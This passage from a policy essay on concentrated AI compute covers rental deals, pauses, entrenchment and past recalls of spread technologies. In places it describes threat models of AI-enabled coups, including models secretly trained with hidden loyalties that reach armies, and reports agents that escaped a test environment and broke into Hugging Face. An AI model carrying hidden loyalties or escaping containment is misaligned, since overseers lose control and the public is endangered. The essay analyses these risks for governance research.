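Stopping the run could also be difficult. In some designs, the remaining machines reorganize themselves when one drops out, so police would have to shut down many sites at once. Kryś and colleagues note that every training network still had some central coordination, though some developers were aiming to eliminate it. Covenant-72B, for example, used a central validator to decide whose contributions to accept, and its participants exchanged data through one company's storage service.

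Barnett suggests several countermeasures. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign intelligence agencies to find hidden networks. They could also lower the number of chips an owner may keep unmonitored, but they would then have to find and inspect many more small owners.

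## Opening up concentrated compute later

Better training methods make scattered chips more useful to a violator, which strengthens the case for keeping compute concentrated for now. But that case also assumes that people can open compute up later, which they could do in at least five ways. The times in the table are rough judgments.

| Way of opening up | Who must agree | How long it takes | Can the holder take it back? |
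|---|---|---|---|
| Renting to more customers | The owner and the customers | Weeks, if chips are free | Yes, when the contract allows |
| Mandated access | The government, perhaps the legislature, but not the owner | Months, or longer if owners sue | Only if the government changes the rule |
| Public purchase of capacity | Whoever controls the budget, and a seller | Weeks to rent, years to build | Yes if the government rents, no if it owns the site |
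| Transfer of whole data centers | The owner, or a court or legislature that overrules it | Months with a willing seller, years without one | Only by buying them back |
| Sale of chips to many owners | Sellers and buyers, and export officials if the buyers are abroad | As long as delivery and installation take | No |

### What renting, mandates and public money can do

Renting is the quickest way to open up concentrated compute. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus capacity, with delivery in May and June. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back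 the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Colossus 1 alone has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so 90 days would give Anthropic little time to replace it.

The two companies later changed the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that, under Anthropic's October filing, neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on another. So even a customer due to pay about $3.1 billion a month had only a few months of certainty.

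SpaceX has a strong reason to keep renting out compute, which now brings in more than half its money, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). That reason lasts only while the rent is worth more to SpaceX than using the chips itself. If AI progress sped up enough to make compute decisive, owners would have more to gain from keeping it for themselves. Renting also gives access only to those who can pay. Reflection AI, one of SpaceX's smaller customers, agreed to pay $150 million a month, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

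A government could order companies to provide access. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making frontier developers use perhaps 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The aim is to slow the development of new models, but the rule would also widen access to existing ones. Customers still couldn't use the companies' chips to train their own models.

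The safety share comes closer to opening up the chips themselves, because companies could meet it by donating compute to outside nonprofits. The group would start at about 5%. For the five developers that used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, that would be about 300,000 H100e, as much as Colossus 1. But the companies could also keep all of it for their own published research.

Governments could instead buy computing time and give it to researchers. SpaceX's original contract covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). The price works out to about $3,850 per chip per month, so 10,000 chips would cost about $460 million a year. Researchers would then depend on both the government's budget and the willingness of the chips' owner to renew the contract.

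A public data center would remove the need to rent from a private owner, but building one takes much longer than renting. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), lists permit backlogs, queues for grid connections, transmission bottlenecks and equipment shortages among the causes of delay.

### The choice between access and ownership

Advocates of concentrating compute may promise to open it up later, either by giving people access to the chips or by spreading ownership widely. Whoever keeps the chips can usually withdraw access, so a promise of access can be broken. Former holders can't take back chips that other people own, but this is the dispersal that advocates of concentration call irreversible. It would give up the ability to pause, so a government could safely allow it only once it was confident that it would never need a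 pause.

It may never become safe enough to disperse the chips. The danger from a given number of dispersed chips grows as algorithms improve, so a government that thinks releasing 500,000 chips is too risky this year may have a stronger reason to refuse next year. It is therefore plausible that access to concentrated compute can be opened up later, but doubtful that ownership can be spread among many small holders.

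The problem is less severe if whole data centers change hands. Suppose a court makes a hyperscaler sell ten sites, each with 100,000 H100e, to ten new companies. The old owner can no longer cut off those sites' customers, but the chips are still in ten large buildings. Under the draft treaty, officials would be expected to register those buildings on the first day. A pause would need the cooperation of ten more companies, which is a fairly small burden. The sale would do less for a university that wanted its own chips, though competition among the new owners might make renting chips cheaper. The old owner might also resist the sale.

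Sellers could also attach conditions to chip sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. On its own, this rule would stop a country that later dropped its regulations from importing more chips, but the country would keep the chips it already had.

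### Access with legal guarantees

The best reply to this dilemma is that the law could protect access, so customers wouldn't have to rely on the owner's goodwill. Many countries forbid electricity companies to disconnect a paying customer without good cause. Compute customers could get similar protection, with long notice periods and a court that could order an owner to restore service. The chips would stay in a few known buildings, where inspectors could still stop a banned training run.

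A legal guarantee of access would give customers more security than an ordinary lease but less than ownership. An owner would have to break the law to cut a customer off, whereas under a lease it could wait for the contract to end. But the legislature could repeal the law, and the government might not enforce it. Much of the power to cut customers off would therefore shift from companies to the state, which would reassure people who fear corporate power more than people who fear an authoritarian government.

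The guarantee would also need an exception for a pause, or tenants could insist on their right to continue training. If officials could invoke the exception whenever they saw a danger, the guarantee would give tenants little protection. A narrower exception could let officials stop only large training runs. Tenants could still use existing models, which Barnett's plan would also permit.

Customers would need a way to tell whether they were getting what the law promised. They can measure how fast rented chips run, but they may not notice if the answers they pay a model for get worse. The policy that Konwinski criticized seems to be the covert limits on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which Goldman (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

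Competition can protect access without a law, as Hadshar and Davidson argued. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of compute, then decided in July to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that a strong new model from OpenAI made the original plan untenable.

### Why a large data center doesn't divide into small ones

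A government couldn't easily split up a modern data center to give out the chips themselves. Nvidia's recent systems connect 72 chips in one cabinet, or rack. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts, nearly as much as 100 average American homes by Epoch AI's conversion, and needs liquid cooling. An ordinary server room uses air cooling and typically supplies about a tenth as much power to each rack.

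One of these racks has the computing power of about 180 H100s. A data center with 100,000 H100e could be split into about 550 racks, and every new owner would need a building with enough power and the right cooling. Buyers who took a rack apart to share it would lose the fast links between its chips. A rack is also 11 times the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, so its owner would have to register it.

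This makes the newest chips less likely to spread among small owners, whether or not a government wants them to. Older chips are easier to divide. H100s often come in air-cooled servers of eight, which many universities could install. They are also reaching the age at which frontier developers usually move on to newer chips. If the hyperscalers sell their H100s as they replace them, many small buyers could soon afford some.

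Handing over a whole site is simpler. According to Constantin (2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, so it rented the site to Anthropic.

Small owners could also buy racks and leave them in the large building, as people own apartments in a block. They could sell their racks or decide what to run on them. But the building's operator would still control the power and cooling, so in practice their ownership would be close to legally guaranteed access.

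### Two models that went offline

Events in 2026 show how quickly access to AI models can close and reopen, though no hardware changed hands.

In April, Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it was unusually good at hacking. On June 9, it released Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made "safe for general use". Anthropic opened up this level of capability in two months without needing anyone else's agreement, though it did so by releasing a new model with added safeguards rather than the one it had restricted.

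Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The US government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It removed the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned on July 1.

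The government closed access to two leading models in a day and allowed it again within three weeks. It couldn't have done that if thousands of people had already downloaded the models, so the episode gives some support to the case for concentration.

But the customers had no say in either decision. Anthropic could relax the restriction it had imposed in April, but to end the one the Commerce Department had imposed in June, it needed the department's consent and had to accept conditions.

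This was also an easy test of whether access reopens after being closed, because Anthropic was losing business while its models were offline and the government had no obvious reason to keep them offline forever. The argument for concentration has to hold in a harder case, where the holders of compute gain from keeping others out. Opening up chips would usually take longer too, because new owners would need to negotiate contracts and might need new buildings, whereas Anthropic could restore its models on hardware it was already using.

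### Compute that builds up during a pause

The end of a pause could be a dangerous time to start opening up compute. Companies may keep adding chips during a pause even though they can't use them to train better models. The AI Futures Project warns that this spare compute could allow very fast progress once an international agreement ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists an "overhang" of compute or algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire.

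*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how large the effect could be with a model of the period between an AI system that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A developer that pauses for a year therefore restarts with four times as much compute and does research twice as fast.

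If the pause comes at the start of this period and lasts n years, Gan's equations imply that the remaining work takes 12 × log₂(1.83 + 2ⁿ) − 12n months.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart (1 = no pause) | Months from restart to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 |
| 1 year | 4 | 11.2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 64 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 1.0 |

The last row is probably unrealistic, because companies might not keep doubling their compute for five years if they couldn't train better models. But even the one-year pause removes more than a third of the time governments would otherwise have to respond to new systems.

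Faster progress can be safer in this model, because some of the danger comes from each month that a risky system is in use, and a faster developer spends fewer months at each stage. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, though a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The result assumes that a given advance in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, the faster restart after a pause could cancel the benefit.

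Growing compute can also undermine a pause before it ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years of compute growth, it would need only 5.7, so the leader would have less time to detect the violation and respond. In this example, both countries gain enough from the agreement to pay for the necessary monitoring only until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

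The AI Futures Project suggests that, as a temporary measure, a government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers during a pause. More people would benefit from the chips, but the owners could switch them back to training as soon as the pause ended. If the same few companies still owned the chips, the resulting burst of progress could increase their lead within months, while a contested sale of their data centers might take years.

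## How holders of concentrated compute could entrench themselves

Entrenchment occurs when the holders of power use it to make that power harder to remove. Companies that came out of a pause with a growing lead would be one example. People who worry about entrenchment often treat three different outcomes as one: a few companies might keep a market lead for many years, they might gain enough influence over regulators to escape restraint, or a small group might gain political control that nobody else could end.

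| Outcome | What could still correct it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Durable market lead | New competitors, courts, legislatures | A tendency toward it, clearest among chip suppliers |
| Capture of regulators | Elections, courts, the press, other governments | Companies ask for favorable rules, but nobody has shown that they control the regulators |
| Permanent political control | Nothing that people could rely on | Forecasts about more capable AI |

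Market dominance and political control can each occur without the other. A water company can keep its monopoly for a century under strict regulation, and a president with loyal AI systems might seize power in a country where no AI company had ever dominated the market.

### How a market lead could sustain itself

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which access to compute lets a company build better models, the models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more chips and data centers. Large companies can also reserve scarce capacity years in advance.

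According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra similarly showed in 2025 that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for general-purpose models toward concentration. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a company with more users spends less on training per user. It can also use the same data and staff for several products.

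The loop can break in several places. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, and even a better model may earn less than renting out the chips would. xAI, for instance, ended up renting Colossus 1 to a competitor. The revenue may also fall short of what the next data center costs. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*, calls the industry's future profits very unproven. She also thinks the dominance of cloud companies helps explain why the industry settled on huge models, since they could bear the cost more easily than smaller competitors. If cheaper methods worked as well, owning a lot of chips would be less of an advantage.

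Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Market | Index | Same score as this many equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
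| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure, the companies that build models and rent out chips are much less concentrated than their suppliers. But the result depends on how we define the market. If we count only the compute that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, the index is about 2,200. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", defines the market even more narrowly, calling the frontier market a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*.

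The index also doesn't measure how long a lead will last. A market where two companies overtake each other every six months can have the same score as one where the same company has led for 20 years. So there is good evidence of a tendency toward concentration, but much less that any particular developer has a lasting lead. Suppliers such as TSMC and ASML are in a stronger position, because a developer that loses access to them has no alternative. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach most of these suppliers because they are under foreign or state control.

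### How money could become political influence

Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power. It has money to spend on politics and profits to protect. If it wins favorable rules, its profits grow, and it can spend more. According to Akimitsu's summary, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) show formally how elites can respond to a change in political institutions by investing in informal power. A legislature might therefore gain the right to break up a cloud company but never use it, because the company spends more on lobbying as soon as the law passes.

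These arguments are about companies in general. Economists disagree about whether American markets have become more concentrated. Akimitsu cites research finding that most US industries grew more concentrated after the late 1990s, and a 2026 paper finding that the median concentration score for narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019. We therefore can't assume that decades of rising concentration have already tested Zingales's loop.

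AI might give companies new ways to exert influence. In *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar suggests that companies could use AI to study each member of Congress and tailor an offer to them, including money and help with re-election. She acknowledges that nobody knows how well this would work. People may also come to rely on AI advisers whose answers favor the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended it.

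Regulators need technical information that the companies have. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that labs could try to "game" the benchmarks that regulation might rely on. A regulator could then believe it was supervising a company strictly while the company decided what the regulator saw.

Rules can also protect large companies even if officials are honest and well informed. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, an opinion piece, compares a pause to India's License Raj, under which companies needed government permits to operate. It argues that big businesses hired lawyers, made friends in government and survived, while rules meant to protect small producers kept them small. The comparison is partisan, but the mechanism is plausible for AI. A $20 million safety assessment is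 a minor expense for Google but may be unaffordable for a new company.

### How customers and governments become dependent

A customer that adapts its data, security and staff training to one cloud company may find it expensive to leave. The provider can then raise prices or change its terms without losing much business. Marciniak calls this "private governance" when the provider's terms settle matters that affect the public, such as what research people may do. He thinks the danger is greatest when a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them.

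Competing models may not solve this if they all run on the same company's servers. Free computing time from a cloud company lets university researchers do work they couldn't otherwise afford, but it may also steer them toward work that suits the company. The researchers best placed to expose a company's failures may then need its permission to use the chips. Marciniak reviews other people's studies and doesn't measure dependence across the economy, so his evidence shows how this can happen but not how common it is.

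Governments can become dependent too. A very large electricity customer can influence how a region plans its power grid, especially if it can threaten to build elsewhere. Marciniak reports that limited grid capacity has contributed to homebuilding delays in parts of London where data centers compete for connections.

Hadshar worries about a larger change in government finances. Democratic governments have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because workers pay taxes. If AI replaced most workers and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please the companies. In her fictional scenario for 2032, a US president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the compute behind American AI. Economic models built on that company's systems predict disaster, and the president's proposal fails.

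We are a long way from that. By Hadshar's figures, no company today earns even 1% of GDP. Compute owners also depend on their customers. SpaceX, for example, relies heavily on renting out compute and would suffer if its main customers left.

### When AI does the research

AI could widen a company's lead by taking over the work of improving AI. The company that automates this work first gets better models sooner and uses them to do more research. Compute is central to this argument because the automated researchers would be software. A company with twice as many chips could run roughly twice as many of them and would also have more compute for their experiments.

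Some of this has already happened. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code is only one part of AI research, and it doesn't show that AI can choose good experiments or that each improvement makes the next one easier.

A lead of the same length can matter more if AI progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that developers were increasing training compute 4.5-fold a year, while better training methods and improvements made after training each added a further factor of three. It puts the combined growth in "effective" compute at more than 30-fold a year. At 30-fold, the leader has about 5.5 times as much effective compute as a company six months behind. If AI made everyone's progress three times faster, six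 months would bring as much progress as 18 months used to, and the leader would have about 160 times as much.

The practical difference may be smaller, because a model with 160 times as much effective compute isn't 160 times as useful. Catching up also takes much less compute than leading. Hadshar acknowledges that automated research might produce only a short burst of progress, which would give slower companies time to catch up.

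A technical lead could become an economic one if it lasted. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the world's income and doubles its income every year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would have half the world's income after about seven years and 99% after about 14. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world" but notes that many complications make it less likely. The company would need customers who could pay, as well as electricity and land that other people own, and governments would have years to notice what was happening.

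### When rulers no longer need many people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. The Manhattan Project, for example, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Those who want to seize or keep power need soldiers to fight and officials to process paperwork, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for human cooperation.

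Hadshar's overview describes several ways a small group could use military AI systems to seize a country. The systems' designers might make them loyal to a head of state instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve them secretly, and the hidden loyalty might pass to later models and eventually reach the army. A group with much better cyberattack tools might hack the military's systems and disable them or turn them against the government. She also considers an AI advantage so large that its holder could build a secret army or persuade others to give up power.

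A coup might not need a large force, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But mature democracies almost never have coups. The argument assumes that AI would remove whatever has protected them.

Such a coup also requires armies to hand over a great deal to AI. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. Because these dates are 69 years apart for two such similar questions, the survey is weak evidence about when a coup might become possible, though the researchers do take the possibility of full automation seriously.

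AI could also make an illegitimate government harder to remove. Strikes have little effect if AI can do the strikers' work, and an uprising against an AI army would face no human soldiers who might refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. If one government ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it.

Concentrated compute would help with some of these plans more than others. An army whose AI systems ran in one company's data centers could lose them within hours if the company turned against it. To enforce a pause, governments would use the same ability to switch off chips. An army with its own chips, or with models running inside its drones, would be less exposed to the company, but its AI systems could still have a hidden loyalty the company had built into them.

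### Why correction might still work

Competition among the holders of compute makes entrenchment harder. Hadshar points out that most powerful people would lose if one small group gained control, so they have a strong reason to resist. People who want power might also be afraid to seize it with AI systems that could turn on them. But competitors can share an interest in keeping newcomers out, and competition might end if one of them gained a decisive research lead.

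Governments can also still coerce AI companies. In June, export controls took two Anthropic models offline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such companies have already captured the state. But the same power can also protect companies. Huddleston and DeHaven, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, object to the government having the power to choose winners at all, even if it chooses well. A government that decides which models may be sold could reward companies that help it stay in office. The June controls are therefore good evidence against the idea that companies control the government, but not against the idea that a government and its favored companies could entrench themselves together.

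Chinese companies also limit any American lead. *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba are catching up quickly. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices can download a competing model and run it on any suitable chips. This makes it much harder for a developer to keep a monopoly on models. It weakens data center owners less, since the customer may rent those chips from the same cloud company as before. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models, and a lag of a few months would matter more if progress sped up.

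Even if none of these obstacles worked, concentration alone wouldn't prove that reform would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about handing decisions to AI. It describes a path in which people transfer authority, gradually lose agency, lose realistic ways to restore it, and end up permanently disempowered. Each step needs its own evidence, the paper argues, and "delegation alone does not establish this endpoint", because people might keep the right to decide, have replacements available, or have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

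The same argument applies to ownership of chips. Showing that five companies own most of the world's compute is only the first step in showing that they could entrench themselves. Someone making that case would also have to show that the companies could block a reform and that voters, courts and rival companies couldn't overcome them. Likewise, showing that chips have spread doesn't prove that a recall would fail.

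### How many independent holders?

Each additional holder can check the others but might also abuse its own power. Suppose each of n holders has a chance a of trying to abuse its power, and each of the others has a chance b of stopping it. The expected number of successful abuses is then na(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹. The table gives the expected number in 100 repetitions, using an invented 5% for a.

| Number of holders | Each rival has a 50% chance of stopping an abuse | 30% chance | 10% chance |
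|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 19.4 |

Adding one rival to a monopoly doesn't help in the first column and makes things worse in the others. Ten holders are much safer than one if they are reasonably good at stopping each other. If they aren't, every new holder adds to the danger. The formula ignores differences in size. A small holder can do less damage than a large one but is also less able to stop a large one. For example, a university with 100 chips can't compete with Google, though it can criticize it.

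A moderate number of large holders may protect against entrenchment better than thousands of small ones. It would also make a pause easier to enforce, so the two sides of the dispute may have more room to agree than it appears. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) calls for a market that is "contestable" as well as diverse, meaning that new companies must also be able to challenge the old.

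The number of holders also depends on whose abuse we fear. The five hyperscalers count as five holders if we fear that one of them will abuse its power, but they may count as one if we fear an authoritarian US government that could command them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would help against such a government even if the same companies owned the sites.

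A voluntary slowdown is harder when more companies hold compute, though, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem in July, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. Competing companies could solve the problem by coordinating, but that would make them less independent.

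### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

That tension became a public dispute in September. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On September 9, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

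Three days later, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, all within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei also wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate.

Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking for anything in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather discipline the companies through product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, than require official approval for new models. Sacks also warned against treating the companies' motives as altruistic.

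The companies stand to gain from a slowdown. 정, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, notes that they could spend less on training while still earning money from existing products. That would be especially useful to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the largest companies also shaped the safety standards, startups with less money and fewer staff might struggle to meet them.

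*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported a fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as others were trying to catch up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed a different way to organize safety talks. Even before the companies' announcement, AI researchers, executives and academics at a San Francisco meeting at the end of June were worried about the power of the frontier labs, according to *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026).

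The US and Chinese governments were suspicious of the proposed slowdown for opposite reasons. Trump said only China would welcome what he saw as a plot against AI and data centers, while China called the slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

The dispute is hard to settle by asking whether the companies are sincere. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its own work is evidence of real concern, because the company itself bore the burden. But its executives could believe their warnings and still want rules that help OpenAI. We can learn more about whom a slowdown would protect by examining its terms.

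If only the leading companies slow down, their rivals can catch up. The leaders save money but lose some of their lead, so they have a reason to want everyone else to slow down too. A worldwide cap set above today's best models would also let rivals catch up, at least until they reached the cap.

A cap below the compute used to train today's best models would protect the leaders much more. The draft treaty's limit, for instance, is below what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Companies could keep selling the more powerful models they had trained before the limit, while a newcomer couldn't legally use as much compute to train a competitor. Better training methods might eventually let newcomers match those models within the limit, but the treaty would also restrict research into such methods. The critics are therefore right about this kind of pause, even if its supporters have no commercial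 motive.

Sacks suggested that companies worried about superintelligence could agree not to build it, but he also opposed giving them an antitrust exemption. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product is the sort of deal that antitrust law exists to prevent. The companies could each stop independently, but then they would face the prisoner's dilemma again. A government could avoid both problems by setting the limit itself, though Sacks opposes an approval system and the companies would still lobby over the details.

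### When company influence would be reversible

Barnett rates AI company influence as reversible, which is reasonable for lobbying as it works today, because officials can refuse companies' requests and voters can replace officials who grant them. For example, the companies asked for an antitrust waiver in September, and a prominent adviser to the president publicly told them to stop asking.

The rating would remain true only if officials could act against a company without losing services they couldn't replace. The army and the tax office would need other suppliers that were ready to take over. Governments would also need enough revenue from elsewhere to survive a dispute with the companies.

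Officials would also have to find out about abuses. That requires researchers with enough compute to test the companies' claims, employees willing to speak out, and advice from AI systems the companies don't control. If a court ruled against a company, the people or machines enforcing the ruling would have to obey the court.

A strict pause could weaken some of these conditions. Under the draft treaty, small owners' chips would move to monitored facilities, many of which would probably belong to the largest companies. The government would then depend on those companies to help run the pause, and small owners would depend on them for access to their own chips. Company influence that was reversible when a pause began could be much harder to reverse by the time it ended.

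Reform would also have to keep pace with the companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology advancing ten times faster while people and institutions work at their usual speed, and compare this to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A two-year antitrust case would then span 20 years of technological change at today's pace. By the time a judge ordered a company to sell its data centers, they might no longer be the source of its power.

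## Past attempts to recall spread technologies and to undo concentrated power

Courts have broken up powerful companies, though slowly, and governments have tried to recover dangerous goods after letting them spread. None of these cases involved AI chips, but they give some idea of how often reversal works and what it requires.

| Case | Result | Time taken | Cost | Whose consent it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
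| Weapons-usable uranium that the US sent to research reactors | By 2012, 34% had come back and 32% no longer existed in that form | 55 years, unfinished | No full total | Foreign governments and reactor operators |
| Australian gun buyback, 1996–97 | Owners gave up 40–80% of newly banned guns | 12 months | About A$365 million | Nine governments; owners who refused risked prison |
| Stinger missiles in Afghanistan | About 600 of 2,000–2,500 still missing in 1996 | Several years | Reportedly about $65 million | Whoever held each missile |
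| AT&T, 1956 | Opened its patents but sold no businesses | 7 years | No full total | AT&T, the Justice Department and a court |
| AT&T, 1984 | Gave up about three-quarters of its assets | 9 years | No full total | AT&T, the Justice Department and a court |
| Declines in democracy since 1900 | 52% reversed | Varied | Not measured | Varied, including voters, soldiers and foreign states |

### Uranium that the United States lent and sold

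In the 1950s, the United States began supplying other countries with research reactors under a program called Atoms for Peace, in exchange for promises not to develop nuclear weapons. The fuel was often highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. At first the US government leased the uranium and required its return. In 1964 it began selling uranium without that condition, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004). The change resembles moving from renting out chips to selling them.

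The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later tried to trace the highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported. Hanks (2015), in *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*, reports that 22,600 kilograms went to 35 countries between 1957 and 2012, and 7,700 kilograms came back. Another 7,200 kilograms no longer existed as weapons-usable uranium, mostly because operators had diluted it or burned it in reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors* (2014) reports that about 6,100 kilograms remained in 20 countries, with 95% in five of them.

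The commission couldn't reconcile its records for the remaining 1,600 kilograms. Unrecorded transfers between countries or losses in processing could explain the gap, so it isn't proof of theft. But international guidelines call for the strictest protection for as little as 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh fuel, so even a 7% gap is large.

An earlier count, which Congress ordered in 1992, had gone much worse. Officials had 90 days to report where the exported uranium was. They verified the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or less than 7%, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. American estimates matched the foreign holders' figures in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight cases the holders didn't reply in time. The draft treaty on AI would give governments 120 days to register many more owners than the uranium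 had.

The United States could have kept better records from the start, which is much easier than reconstructing them in an emergency. Australia, a large uranium exporter, checks its figures with every trading partner each year and reports the results to its parliament. US agreements generally let Washington ask for an inventory, but officials rarely did so systematically.

Finding the uranium didn't guarantee its return. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) found that 11 of the 34 countries in the return program had sent everything back, and 12 had contracts or plans of their own to dispose of the rest. In the other 11, the US had no agreement to recover it all. Some reactor operators wanted to keep using their fuel to avoid paying to convert to low-enriched uranium, which is very hard to use in a weapon. Informal approaches to Iran and Pakistan failed. US agreements with countries that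 have no nuclear weapons must let the US demand the material back if the country tests a bomb or abandons international safeguards, but as of 2011 the US had never done so.

The recovery rate was low partly by choice. About 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms weren't eligible for return in 2011, mostly because the US had no way to dispose of that type of fuel and considered it well protected where it was. But even of the 5,200 kilograms that were eligible in 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general expected only about half to be recovered, according to Government Executive's *Energy Department restructures efforts to recover foreign uranium* (2004).

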